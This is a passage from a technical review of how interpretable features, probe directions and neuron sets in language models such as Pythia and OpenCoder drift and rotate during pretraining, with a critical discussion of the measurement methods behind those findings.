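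Part of the contrast comes from selection. Carriers had to fire similarly at neighbouring checkpoints but didn't have to point in similar directions, so their firing patterns were bound to look more stable. Selection can't explain all of the contrast, because a chain of barely acceptable matches would leave almost no correlation in firing between step 1,000 and the end. Random differences between SAEs can't easily explain the whole change in cosine either, because the SAEs at later checkpoints were also trained separately and their directions were closer to the final ones.

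SAE-Track reports a similar result using a different method of following features. Xu and colleagues measured the cosine between each feature's direction and its final direction, mainly in layer 4 of Pythia-410M. The cosine was low at first, rose quickly in the middle phase, and levelled off at high values late in training. They found broadly the same pattern in Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and two GPT-2 models. As in any comparison with the final checkpoint, the late plateau is better evidence that feature directions settle than the earlier rise is.

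They also plotted the paths of individual directions and marked when each feature had formed. Many directions kept moving after that point. This supports late drift, but the drift section does not give a typical angle for the later movement or the step at which it ended.

The researchers counted a feature as formed once its meaning was stable, which they judged by reading the inputs that activated it most strongly. If a feature fires on thousands of tokens, those inputs can stay the same while its weaker responses change. Some of the drift after formation could therefore accompany a change in what the feature does.

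To check whether starting from old weights had produced the pattern, Xu and colleagues ran SAE-Track backwards, retraining the final SAE on successively earlier checkpoints. Features formed and directions converged in much the same way as before.

Comparing the forward and backward series helps check for lag. If a direction in the model turned at step 20,000 but each SAE needed several checkpoints to catch up, the forward series would show the turn too late and the backward series would show it too early. Broad agreement between the two suggests that lag did not create the overall pattern. However, both series are biased toward smooth change, and neither tests for a common rotation.

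Ge and colleagues report a much sharper turn. In Pythia-160M, feature directions before and after about step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, and after that they rotated gradually. But most of these features only began to form around then. The crosscoder keeps a short decoder column for a feature even at checkpoints where the feature is absent, and its direction there means little. The sharp turn may therefore reflect the features forming, and the gradual rotation afterwards is better evidence of drift.

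The crosscoder's final directions were also noticeably similar to those from shortly after step 1,000, whereas Stecher and colleagues found almost no similarity at step 1,000 itself. The timing may explain the difference. In three Pythia models, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder-like dictionary to the rows of the readout matrix, a method that needs no activations. They found that the readout reorganised most between step 512 and about step 1,600, so a direction measured at step 1,000 comes from the middle of a rapid change, at least at the output end of the network.

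Stecher and colleagues have no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so their carriers could have done much of their turning soon after step 1,000. Direction would still settle after firing pattern, but the delay would be a few thousand steps instead of most of the run. Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 2,000 to 9,000 could help narrow down when the carriers turned.

### What the model depends on

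A feature's direction matters more if the model relies on that feature. To test this reliance, Stecher and colleagues removed groups of features from all four layers at once and measured the increase in loss. They compared the carriers with two control groups of about the same size. "Non-persistent roots" also fire broadly, and their firing patterns contain those of many narrower features, but they did not last long enough to be carriers. "Leaves" are features whose firing patterns contain those of no other features, and the researchers matched them to the carriers by layer and firing frequency.

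The table also includes two tests in which the researchers kept the carriers but replaced part of the final SAE with its counterpart from step 1,000. The figures are increases in loss, measured in nats, with 95% intervals in brackets where the paper gives them.

| Change to the final model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Remove carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Remove non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
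| Remove leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |
| Restore carriers' decoder directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Restore carriers' encoder rows from step 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

An increase of 0.90 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 41% of the probability it gave before. Removing the carriers did the most damage of the three removals in both models, although in Pythia-160M the interval overlaps with the one for the non-persistent roots. In Pythia-410M, removing the leaves did more damage than removing the non-persistent roots, so a feature's broad position in the hierarchy doesn't predict its importance in that model. This weakens the claim that the model is organised around a scaffold of broad features.

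In Pythia-160M, the carriers that mattered most had no clear interpretation. Removing all 32 carriers with fairly clear interpretations, such as words that introduce a contrast, raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, almost the whole effect, though with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Many of these 19 respond to fragments of characters or to encoding errors. The results for this model are therefore mainly evidence about low-level text processing, and they may not apply to a direction for truth or sentiment.

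Restoring the old decoder directions raised the loss by 0.96 and 0.61 nats, slightly more than removing the carriers entirely. That makes sense if the old directions are unrelated to what the final model uses, because the model then loses each feature's useful contribution and gets an unhelpful one instead.

The test adds something that a low cosine can't show. Suvorikova and colleagues compare features by what happens to the output when each is removed. If the rest of the network acts as a fixed matrix J, then

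similarity of effect = firing similarity × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂).

Two perpendicular directions can have the same effect if J maps them to the same vector. If the carriers' old and new directions had the same effect in the final network, restoring the old ones would have barely hurt its performance.

Restoring the encoder rows is harder to interpret. Stecher and colleagues use it as a comparison for the decoder test and conclude that most of the carriers' importance depends on the later adjustment of their directions. But an encoder row is also a direction, the one along which the SAE measures a feature's strength, so an old row can give the wrong strength for the final activations even if the feature still responds to the same inputs. A control with columns from a second SAE at the final checkpoint would also help, because it would show how much damage mixing two SAEs causes by itself.

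A feature's importance can change during training even if the feature persists. Ge and colleagues studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with a noun several words earlier. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for the right verb. To do this, they multiplied the feature's change in strength between the singular and plural versions by the effect of a small change in that strength on the preference. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features for the phrase between noun and verb. Three features connected with such phrases were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt verb agreement, and keeping only a few tens was enough to recover it.

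In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a layer a model needs at each checkpoint, rather than individual features. They tested seven language models with 70 million to about one billion parameters. They split the output of one MLP at a time into components, fitted a mask that kept as few components as possible, and put the reduced output back into the model.

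Masks they fitted to preserve the model's predictions kept a median of 6.6% of the available components, counting partly kept ones as fractions, and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Masks they fitted to reconstruct the activations kept 73%. The smaller masks reproduced the activations very badly, with a median error of 0.96 on a scale where replacing every activation with the average scores 1. The predictions at that point evidently depended little on most of the variation in the MLP's output. The smaller masks may have seemed sufficient partly because the model could predict accurately without that MLP, since the residual stream carries information around it.

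Bernas and colleagues also tested whether components from earlier checkpoints could replace those of the final model. They learned an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from the earlier component strengths to the final ones. The substitution lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Using components from the latest checkpoint before the final one disturbed the predictions only about 4% less than using those from the earliest. The final checkpoint is excluded from this comparison because there the map only has to reproduce the same components.

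The results are weak evidence that the final components were almost fully available from the start. The reconstruction error was 1.006, slightly worse than using the average activation, so the test probably couldn't distinguish good substitutes from poor ones. Bernas and colleagues warn that a flexible map can succeed without real continuity. They also state that their method neither tracks individual concepts nor identifies when one becomes sufficient, so the experiments don't provide a timetable, despite the paper's title.

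### Function first, or a common rotation?

Stecher and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that features acquire their function before their direction. There is reasonably good evidence that many long-lived features respond to nearly the right inputs early and that their decoder columns change a great deal afterwards. But a rotation shared by all the features could produce the same observations without changing how the features relate to one another.

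Suppose that after step 1,000, training rotates a layer's activations together with every feature's encoder row and decoder direction. Rotation preserves dot products, so each feature still fires on the same inputs. But its old and new decoder directions can be at any angle, and for a random rotation in 768 dimensions they would be nearly perpendicular. Restoring the old decoder direction would then damage the final model because later layers would use the new one. Restoring the old encoder row would also damage the model.

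For example, two features might point at 0 and 60 degrees in a plane at step 1,000, and at 90 and 150 degrees at the end of training. Each then has a cosine of zero with its old direction, but the angle between the two features is still 60 degrees. A researcher who tracked only one of them would report that it had lost its original direction.

None of the three tracking studies describes aligning the activation spaces before comparing directions. Any rotation common to all the features is included in the cosines of Stecher and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, and in the crosscoder projections of Ge and colleagues. The affine map of Bernas and colleagues does not provide this alignment, because it links component strengths rather than the directions of individual features, and it can stretch and mix them as well as rotate them.

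A common rotation leaves the angles between features unchanged, so comparing those angles across checkpoints can test whether the features moved together. In one layer of Pythia-160M, 22 of the eventual carriers were present at step 1,000, which gives 231 pairs to compare. If the angles are the same at the end of training, the carriers moved together; if not, at least some moved individually. A second test is to repeat the transplant after rotating the old columns with the best Procrustes alignment between the two checkpoints. A loss increase near zero would point to a common rotation, and one still near 0.96 nats would point to movement of the individual features.

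Any common rotation may have been incomplete. In both models, restoring the old encoder rows did less damage than removing the carriers, which suggests that the old rows could still pick up part of the right signal. This is uncertain because each SAE allows only 32 features to be active at a time. If the old rows rarely fired, other features could have taken their places and limited the damage.

The readout provides another hint. He and colleagues took Pythia-1B's last-layer activation at step 1,000 for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The readout from that step scored "is" above "are", but the readout from the end of training, applied to the same activation, scored the correct "are" higher. If the last layer had been rotated completely at random between the two checkpoints, the final readout would still have picked "are" half the time. This one prompt is therefore weak evidence, and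 it concerns a different model and layer from the carriers.

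## Can a concept stay readable while what carries it changes?

A concept can stay readable for most of training while the directions and neurons that carry it change. In several language models, newly fitted probes nearly reach their final accuracy within the first tenth of training, but the directions they find keep turning. In a code model that Wilam followed for two trillion tokens, the neurons that responded most to each Python element were still changing at the last checkpoint.

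### Whole layers

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compares each layer during training with the same layer at the end of training, in five Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison uses what the attention and the MLP in each layer add to the residual stream. The paper measures similarity with linear CKA, which does not detect a rotation applied to all the activations together.

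By 20% of the way through training, or about step 29,000, the largest model's average similarity to its final checkpoint was 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention. In the two smallest models it was around 0.5. Early layers converged sooner than late ones at every size, and the larger models were ahead mainly because more of their late layers converged early. In the small models, many layers resembled their final state only near the end of training, when the similarity has to reach 1 anyway.

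Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training. That is a generous reading of CKA scores of 0.7 and 0.8, because a layer can score that high after losing patterns that a concept depends on. For example, if a layer's output consists of ten uncorrelated patterns of equal strength and two are replaced by unrelated patterns, CKA is exactly 0.8, but a concept that depended on either of those two would be lost.

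They also found that layers whose weights and gradients had a higher effective rank tended to converge earlier. The correlation was strong for attention but only 0.11 for the MLP weights of the largest model. They didn't test whether changing a layer's rank changes when it converges, so the finding doesn't show that low rank slows convergence.

### New probes at every checkpoint

A probe tests for one property instead of examining a whole layer. Using ten random seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores typically level off while the probes' subspaces keep rotating. The curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99 for the scores and 0.94 for the subspace angles.

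The runs differed more in their individual answers. On multiple-choice tests, agreement between runs of the same size was only about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, had spikes in their loss and ended with unusual accuracy. A single Pythia run therefore reliably indicates when a property becomes readable, but not the exact answers another run would give.

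The probing method comes from *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), which studied BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, using five seeds, two million training steps and nine tasks. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, the angle had fallen to between 5 and 20 degrees. Rotation per step fell much more than these angles did, because 29 checkpoints covered the first 20,000 steps and another 29 covered the remaining 1.98 million.

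At the same training step, subspaces from different seeds were more than 80 degrees apart, or nearly perpendicular, although the probes scored about equally well on them. When models had the same starting weights but slightly different training data, their subspaces were about 60 degrees apart. So almost unrelated directions can carry the same information, and in these models the starting weights affected the directions more than small differences in the data did.

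The angles within a run also come partly from changes in how much each probe draws on each layer. Each probe reads a weighted mixture of all the layers, and the weights are learned along with the classifier. In BERT, this mixture kept changing until about step 500,000, with the weights shifting toward lower layers for the topic probe and higher layers for the sentiment probe. If a probe switches from layer 4 to layer 9, its subspace can turn even if both layers are unchanged. Fitting the probes to one layer at a time would separate this effect from directions turning within a layer.

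Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured codelength, which is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who has the activations, including the cost of describing the probe:

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y | x)] + KL(β ‖ γ).

The first term of the codelength is large if the probe gives the right labels low probability. The second is large if the probe's weights β have to move far from a simple default γ. Codelength can therefore fall while accuracy stays the same, because a simpler probe can reach the same accuracy. In BERT, the codelength for parts of speech kept falling after the score had levelled off. In Pythia, codelength and score both levelled off at around step 10,000.

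### An old probe on a newer model

Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint shows that the information is still available, but not that the old direction still works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether old probes still work, but it compared models before and after distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, rather than checkpoints from one pretraining run.

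Distillation rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees. If the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, a probe off by an angle θ would keep cos θ of the separation between them, which is 82% to 86% here. The probes from before distillation kept more, 88% to 98%.

One possible explanation is that the clouds of activations aren't round. Suppose the activations vary half as much along the direction the old probe tilts toward as along the concept's current direction. The tilt then adds less noise, and a probe that is off by 35 degrees keeps 94% of the separation, compared with 82% if the clouds were round. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to how well an old probe will work.

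Directions built the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt was longer than the median, rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety either.

### What a high score can hide

Once probe accuracy is near its maximum, it can't rise much further even if the representation keeps improving. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran into this problem in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, which used OLMo-2 1B, a language model with public checkpoints. The probes distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral versions such as "She greeted the woman". Averaged over the 16 layers, accuracy was 59% before training, 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. The measurements stop there, after 76 billion tokens, which is less than 4% of the tokens used to train the finished model.

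Reblitz-Richardson proposes fragility as a second measure. It is based on the critical noise σ*, the smallest amount of random noise that brings the probe's accuracy below 60%:

σ* = min{σ : accuracy(h + ε) < 0.6}, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here h is the activation vector and ε is noise with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The tested values of σ were 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A low critical noise means the representation is fragile.

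The average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat. Most of the fall came from a change in the size of the activations rather than from the representation becoming less robust.

Shrinking the activations can lower the critical noise without changing how the examples are arranged. If every test example is one unit from the probe's boundary, on the correct side, accuracy is 63% with noise of 3 and 54% with noise of 10, so the critical noise is 10. If all the activations shrink by half, every example is half a unit from the boundary, accuracy with noise of 3 falls to 57%, and the critical noise drops to 3.

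Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test after scaling each layer's activations to the same average size at every checkpoint. Critical noise then stayed nearly flat, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. So fragility keeps changing after accuracy levels off only when measured in raw units, and that change is little evidence that the concept itself became easier or harder to disrupt. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends raw noise for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer, but the rescaled results are a reason to doubt that advice, since a layer's activations can grow or shrink during training.

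The better evidence for fragility comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on the works of Darwin. Probe accuracy at the best layer was 74% or 75% for all three copies. After the correction for scale, critical noise was lowest for the copy trained on repeated statements, at 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for its difference from the copy trained on stories was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero. The effect is small and comes from a single-author study of one model.

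A probe can also score highly by detecting something much simpler than the concept of interest. On the moral sentences, a classifier that used only which words were present reached 86%. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote a harder set, in which the moral meaning depends on a combination of words. In one pair, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent or a guilty prisoner. The probe was trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words. Its accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to about 82% by step 9,000 and stayed there until step 36,000. The harder property also became readable early, though later than the loaded words did.

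Probes for harmful requests are especially prone to this problem. Harmful prompts tend to contain telltale words and often differ in format from the harmless prompts used for comparison, so a direction can separate the two groups almost perfectly in a model that has barely started training. A near-perfect score that early is more likely to reflect superficial cues than a learned concept of harm. Changing the wording and sentence structure of the test prompts is a better check than testing on more prompts of the same kind.

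### Readable before steerable

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to test whether the output changes as expected. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CrystalCoder, a model of about seven billion parameters, at checkpoints 15,000 steps apart.

They extracted a direction for each of six emotions from pairs of short scenarios. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for another emotion from those for the target emotion, and used the direction in which these differences varied most. They added this direction to ten of the upper layers and had ChatGPT rate how strongly the output expressed the emotion.

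Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger when prompted well before that point. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and were still hard to steer at the end of training. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones.

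The late onset is hard to date precisely. She and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, so the results describe the fine-tuned copies, and some checkpoints may have benefited from fine-tuning more than others. They also used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, which becomes weaker relative to the activations if these grow during training and stronger if they shrink.

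She and colleagues found that the direction for an emotion often changed abruptly near the point where steering began to work, but their extraction method makes this change hard to interpret. The method always picks the strongest source of variation. The emotion direction may really have turned, or the method may have switched to it from something unrelated, such as the topic of the scenarios, when the emotion direction had already been there for some time. A difference of means would have been less likely to switch in this way.

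The results show that readability and control are separate. A probe can use any difference between two sets of activations, including one that the rest of the network ignores. Steering along a direction works only if later layers respond to it. So if a concept is readable at 5% of training, we still know little about when steering along its direction would change the model's behaviour.

### Python elements and their neurons

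Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B, which supplied the dating rule discussed earlier, used the same Python elements to measure the model's behaviour, its dependence on particular neurons and the choice of neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) explains how the neurons were chosen.

Each neuron's activation x is first converted to z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code at similar positions. The neuron's response to an element is then

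response = mean z (element in its role) − mean z (same token outside its role).

For the "for" loop, the first average comes from prompts in which "for" starts a loop, and the second mostly from prompts in which it appears in a comment, a string or a name. A response of 2 means that the neuron's activation is on average two of its ordinary standard deviations higher for the loop than for the word alone. The element's neuron set is the 5% of neurons with the largest responses, or 7,373 out of 147,456.

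**Behaviour.** Wilam measured the loss at positions where the grammar strongly constrains the next token, such as the colon at the end of a line that starts a loop. Only 16 of the 169 elements have such positions, and these gave 24 loss curves. Between 4 billion and 84 billion tokens, 15 of the curves fell. Over the remaining 96% of training, 20 were flat, four rose and none fell. With the strictest definition of "flat", 14 of the 24 counted as rising.

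The model was still learning in general, since its loss on ordinary text kept falling. Its loss on later uses of a loop variable also stayed well above zero, so it had learned the grammar of loops much better than it had learned to predict their contents.

In the trained model, probes trained separately at each checkpoint could distinguish an element in its role from the same token outside that role almost perfectly. Their median accuracy on the residual stream was 65% in the untrained model, 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, and 99.9% both at 84 billion tokens and at the end. The test examples used code structures that the probes hadn't seen in training, so the probes couldn't succeed just by memorising them. As in the other studies, the scores don't show whether a probe from an earlier checkpoint would still have worked at a later one.

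**Dependence on the neurons.** Wilam zeroed all the neurons in an element's current set and measured how much more the loss rose than it did after zeroing random sets of the same size. The last row of the table gives the result of zeroing the set found at 84 billion tokens in the model at the end of training. Two of the 16 elements had no such earlier set to test.

| Checkpoint and set removed | Median extra loss, nats (95% interval) | Elements above the random average | Elements above all 320 random sets |
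|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, current set | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.14) | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion tokens, current set | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.66) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2 trillion tokens, current set | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2 trillion tokens, old set | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.42) | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

Wilam concludes that the model's reliance on the current neurons grew until the end of training. The evidence for growth up to 84 billion tokens is fairly good, but the later increase is less certain because the intervals for 0.25 and 0.40 overlap almost completely and the counts in the last two columns are the same. Individual elements also vary widely around the medians. Removing the neurons for "try" raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing a random set, while two elements showed no extra loss.

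The random sets may also be too easy a comparison. Neurons in one element's set are often in many others, and three neurons are in all 169 sets. A random set contains fewer of these widely used neurons, so some of the extra damage may come from losing neurons that matter to Python code in general. Random sets matched for how many elements' sets each neuron appears in would test this.

By the end of training, only 14% of the neurons in a typical old set, taken at 84 billion tokens, were still in the current set, compared with 5% expected by chance. Removing the old set raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, but the interval included zero, so Wilam could not distinguish the two overall. Removing the old set also raised the loss by less than removing the current set, with a median difference of 0.28 nats.

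But the old neurons still mattered for some elements. For four of the 14, removing the old set did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets. By chance, we would expect this for almost none of the 14. The 14% of neurons that remained in the set may explain it, or some of the neurons that dropped out may still have contributed from below the 5% cut-off.

### Neurons that leave and return

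By Wilam's dating rule, none of the 169 neuron sets settled during the main training run. The test with artificial settling points makes it unlikely that the rule missed any abrupt settling between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, though it could have missed gradual settling late in training.

The sets changed more slowly over time. During the period after 84 billion tokens, turnover in excess of noise between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart fell from 40% to 30%, which is still about twice the turnover caused by noise alone. Set size made little difference. Wilam repeated the analysis with six cut-offs, which kept between about 0.5% and 10% of the neurons, and no set settled under any of them.

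A neuron that left a set often came back. Wilam counted about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints. In 57% of them, the neuron later returned to the same set, compared with 17% for other neurons outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps.

The departures and returns seem to come mainly from real changes in the neurons' responses rather than from small fluctuations around the cut-off. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's response fell by more than the measurement noise, and these neurons returned at a similarly high rate. However, about a third of the neurons that left were still among the top 10%, so a neuron that left the set had not necessarily stopped responding.

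No earlier set of neurons re-formed at a later checkpoint. For 167 of the 169 elements, the set at each checkpoint most resembled the one right before or after it, and sets from different checkpoints were always less similar than sets from two measurements at the same checkpoint. This rules out switching back and forth between a few fixed sets. Wilam describes the pattern as a lasting pool of neurons that can represent an element, from which the model uses a changing sample. The pool is only a description so far, since Wilam hasn't identified which neurons belong to it.

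Some of the change made the neurons depend more on an element's role and less on its spelling. The tokenizer gives "for" one token at the start of an unindented line and another when the line is indented, and the two tokens' embeddings are unrelated. The neuron sets for loops starting with the two tokens shared 44% of the maximum that measurement noise allowed at the first checkpoint, and 59% at the end. The shared part grew for all 12 elements with two such tokens. Wilam gives this comparison only for the beginning and the end, so most of the convergence could have happened early.

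As with critical noise, the trend in response size depended on the units. In raw units, the overall response shrank for 148 of the 169 Python elements. In units of each neuron's ordinary variation, it grew for 144, because that variation was shrinking too. Reporting only the standardised figures would hide the drop in absolute response.

All of these results come from one author's study of a single training run of one model, using generated Python prompts rather than real programs. Wilam cites a similar result for OLMo-7B, where the 1% of neurons most important for a set of 906 facts overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. That makes high turnover less likely to be peculiar to OpenCoder, but it doesn't confirm that turnover slowly declines or that neurons that drop out later return.

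### Why the measures disagree

The results for layers, probes and neurons are compatible because each measure ignores different kinds of change.

| Measure | Unaffected by | Responds to |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Common rotation or common change of scale | Changes in how inputs relate to one another, mainly in strong patterns |
| Accuracy of a new probe | In principle, any reversible linear change to the activations | Loss of linearly readable information |
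| Accuracy of an old probe | Changes at right angles to its direction | Changes along its direction |
| Angle between new probes | Changes of scale, turns within the subspace | Turns of the subspace, including common rotations, and noise from refitting |
| Steering | Changes that later layers ignore | Changes in how later layers use the direction |
| Set of most responsive neurons | Common rotation of the residual stream | Changes in how the response is spread over neurons |
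| Loss at fixed positions | Any internal change that preserves the predictions | Changes in the predictions |

For example, suppose neurons 7 and 12 in an MLP write the same vector to the residual stream. Early in training only neuron 7 responds to loops, and later only neuron 12 does. The MLP's output is the same at both points, so CKA is 1, the loss is unchanged, and a probe on the residual stream works as well as before without refitting. But the neuron set has changed completely, and removing neuron 7 now has no effect.

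The set of most responsive neurons can also change a lot even when the responses change only moderately. When Wilam measured the same checkpoint twice, the responses of all the neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, but the two top-5% sets shared only 84% of their members. If responses across neurons followed a bell curve, turning the response vector by 26 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.9) would replace about 36% of the set.

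The drift looks smaller when measured across the responses of all the neurons together, without a cut-off. Between checkpoints 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart late in training, the cosine similarity of these responses fell by 0.24 more than noise would explain, to roughly 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. This change is substantial, but the later responses are still clearly related to the earlier ones.

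The sparse-feature studies left open whether features in Pythia changed direction only because the whole residual stream rotated. The neuron results help with this question. If the weights that read from the stream rotate to match, every neuron receives the same input as before and its activation doesn't change. Such a rotation therefore can't explain Wilam's turnover, so at least in OpenCoder, something more than the coordinates of the residual stream was changing. This doesn't show what happened to the Pythia features, since no one has made both measurements on the same model.

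Some groups of neurons stop changing. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traced how Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. In the finished model, ten neurons at the subject pass on whether it is singular or plural, one attention head carries this information to the position before the verb, and eight later neurons control the choice of verb. In this model and in ten 410-million-parameter Pythia runs, the circuit was widely spread at first and generally shrank.

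As Wilam summarises that study, accuracy settled by step 2,000. After that, the attention heads involved kept changing in every run, while the number of neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen that then mostly stayed the same. The study chose neurons for their effect on the verb, whereas Wilam chose them for how strongly they responded to an element. A small group of neurons that the model depends on may therefore be much more stable than the thousands that respond. One could test this in OpenCoder by selecting neurons for their effect on the loss at each checkpoint and applying the same dating rule.

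## Why do representations keep moving after the task is learned?

Representations can keep moving because many different sets of weights give the same outputs, and training continues after the outputs are right. Random sampling of the training data can move a network from one such set of weights to another. Some optimisers can do the same without any noise, and a tiny remaining gradient can keep changing the weights long after accuracy reaches 100%.

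### A rotation that costs nothing

Suppose a layer turns its input x into a representation h = Ux, and the readout turns that into outputs y = Wh. Let R be a rotation. If training replaces U with RU and W with WRᵀ, the representation becomes Rh, and the outputs are

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = W(RᵀR)h = Wh,

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Rotations preserve lengths, so the sum of the squared weights in U and W is also unchanged. Neither the prediction loss nor weight decay resists the turn.

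A representation h = (1, 2) and a readout with weights w = (3, 1) for one answer give a score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Rotating both a quarter turn anticlockwise moves h to (−2, 1) and w to (−1, 3), and the score is still 2 + 3 = 5. But a concept that lay along the horizontal axis now lies along the vertical one, so its cosine with its old direction is zero. The old readout would give the new representation a score of −5.

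Doubling h and halving w would also preserve the score, but weight decay penalizes that change. If the squared weights in U and in W each add up to 1, the total rises from 2 to 4.25. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) make the general point that any invertible matrix could replace R in a linear network without weight decay, but only rotations and reflections add no penalty with it.

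If the loss is flat along a rotation, the weights can rotate without raising the loss, but the gradient has no component in that direction, so something else has to move them.

### What limits rotation in a transformer

*ARO* (2026) points out that the residual stream of a transformer has nearly the same freedom, but only if every matrix that reads from or writes to it, including the embeddings and the unembedding, is rotated to match.

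Normalisation layers restrict this freedom. A common type, RMSNorm, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation does not change. But it usually then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. If a readout has a weight of 1 on a coordinate with a gain of 2, and a rotation moves the feature to a coordinate with a gain of 1, the weight has to grow to 2 to give the same output, which increases the weight-decay penalty. Layer normalisation, which Pythia uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so a rotation that changes neither the output nor the penalty would have to leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place. The modular-addition transformers of Nanda and colleagues have no normalisation layers, so neither restriction applies to them.

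Neurons restrict rotation much more, because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). A quarter turn changes the input to (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, but rotating the original output gives (0, 1). No rotation of the later weights can correct this mismatch for every input. Neurons can still swap places without changing the network's outputs.

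An attention head's queries and keys can rotate together without changing its output, because the head uses only their dot products. The same holds for the values and the output matrix. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, count 580,608 independent rotations of this kind in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, about 0.5% of its parameter count. They remove the symmetry by adding fixed biases to the queries and values. Rotations within a head don't change the residual stream, so they could mislead someone who tracks query vectors but not someone who tracks a direction in the stream.

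### Optimisers that depend on the axes

Even where the loss ignores a rotation, the optimiser may not. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, asks which update rules turn with the weights, so that a run from rotated starting weights is a rotated copy of the original run. For rules that use only the current gradient G, Singh proves that they do so exactly when the update has the form

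Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G,

where H is any matrix-valued function. A rotation Q turns G into GQ, but (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, so H stays the same and the update simply becomes Φ(G)Q.

Gradient descent, with or without momentum, passes this test, as do Muon and Shampoo, which process whole weight matrices. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor fail it. Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running measure of how large that coordinate's gradient has been, so on the first step every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate. A gradient of (1, 0) therefore produces a step of one learning rate, while the same gradient rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), produces a step 1.41 times as long.

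Adam can turn a representation even without noise. Suppose a score is the dot product of u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 1), and the training objective is to increase it. Gradient descent adds a multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v, which turns u anticlockwise and v clockwise. These turns cancel when each is weighted by the squared length of its vector. Adam's first step adds the same amount to all four coordinates, which turns u anticlockwise but doesn't change v's direction, leaving a net turn.

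Singh also trained pairs of transformers that differed only by rotations inside their attention heads, so each pair started out computing the same function. Under gradient descent, the two models stayed equivalent to within rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as two copies that differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the combined query–key matrices of the Adam pair differed by 56%. These tests cover whole training runs, so they don't show how much Adam rotates a representation after the task is learned.

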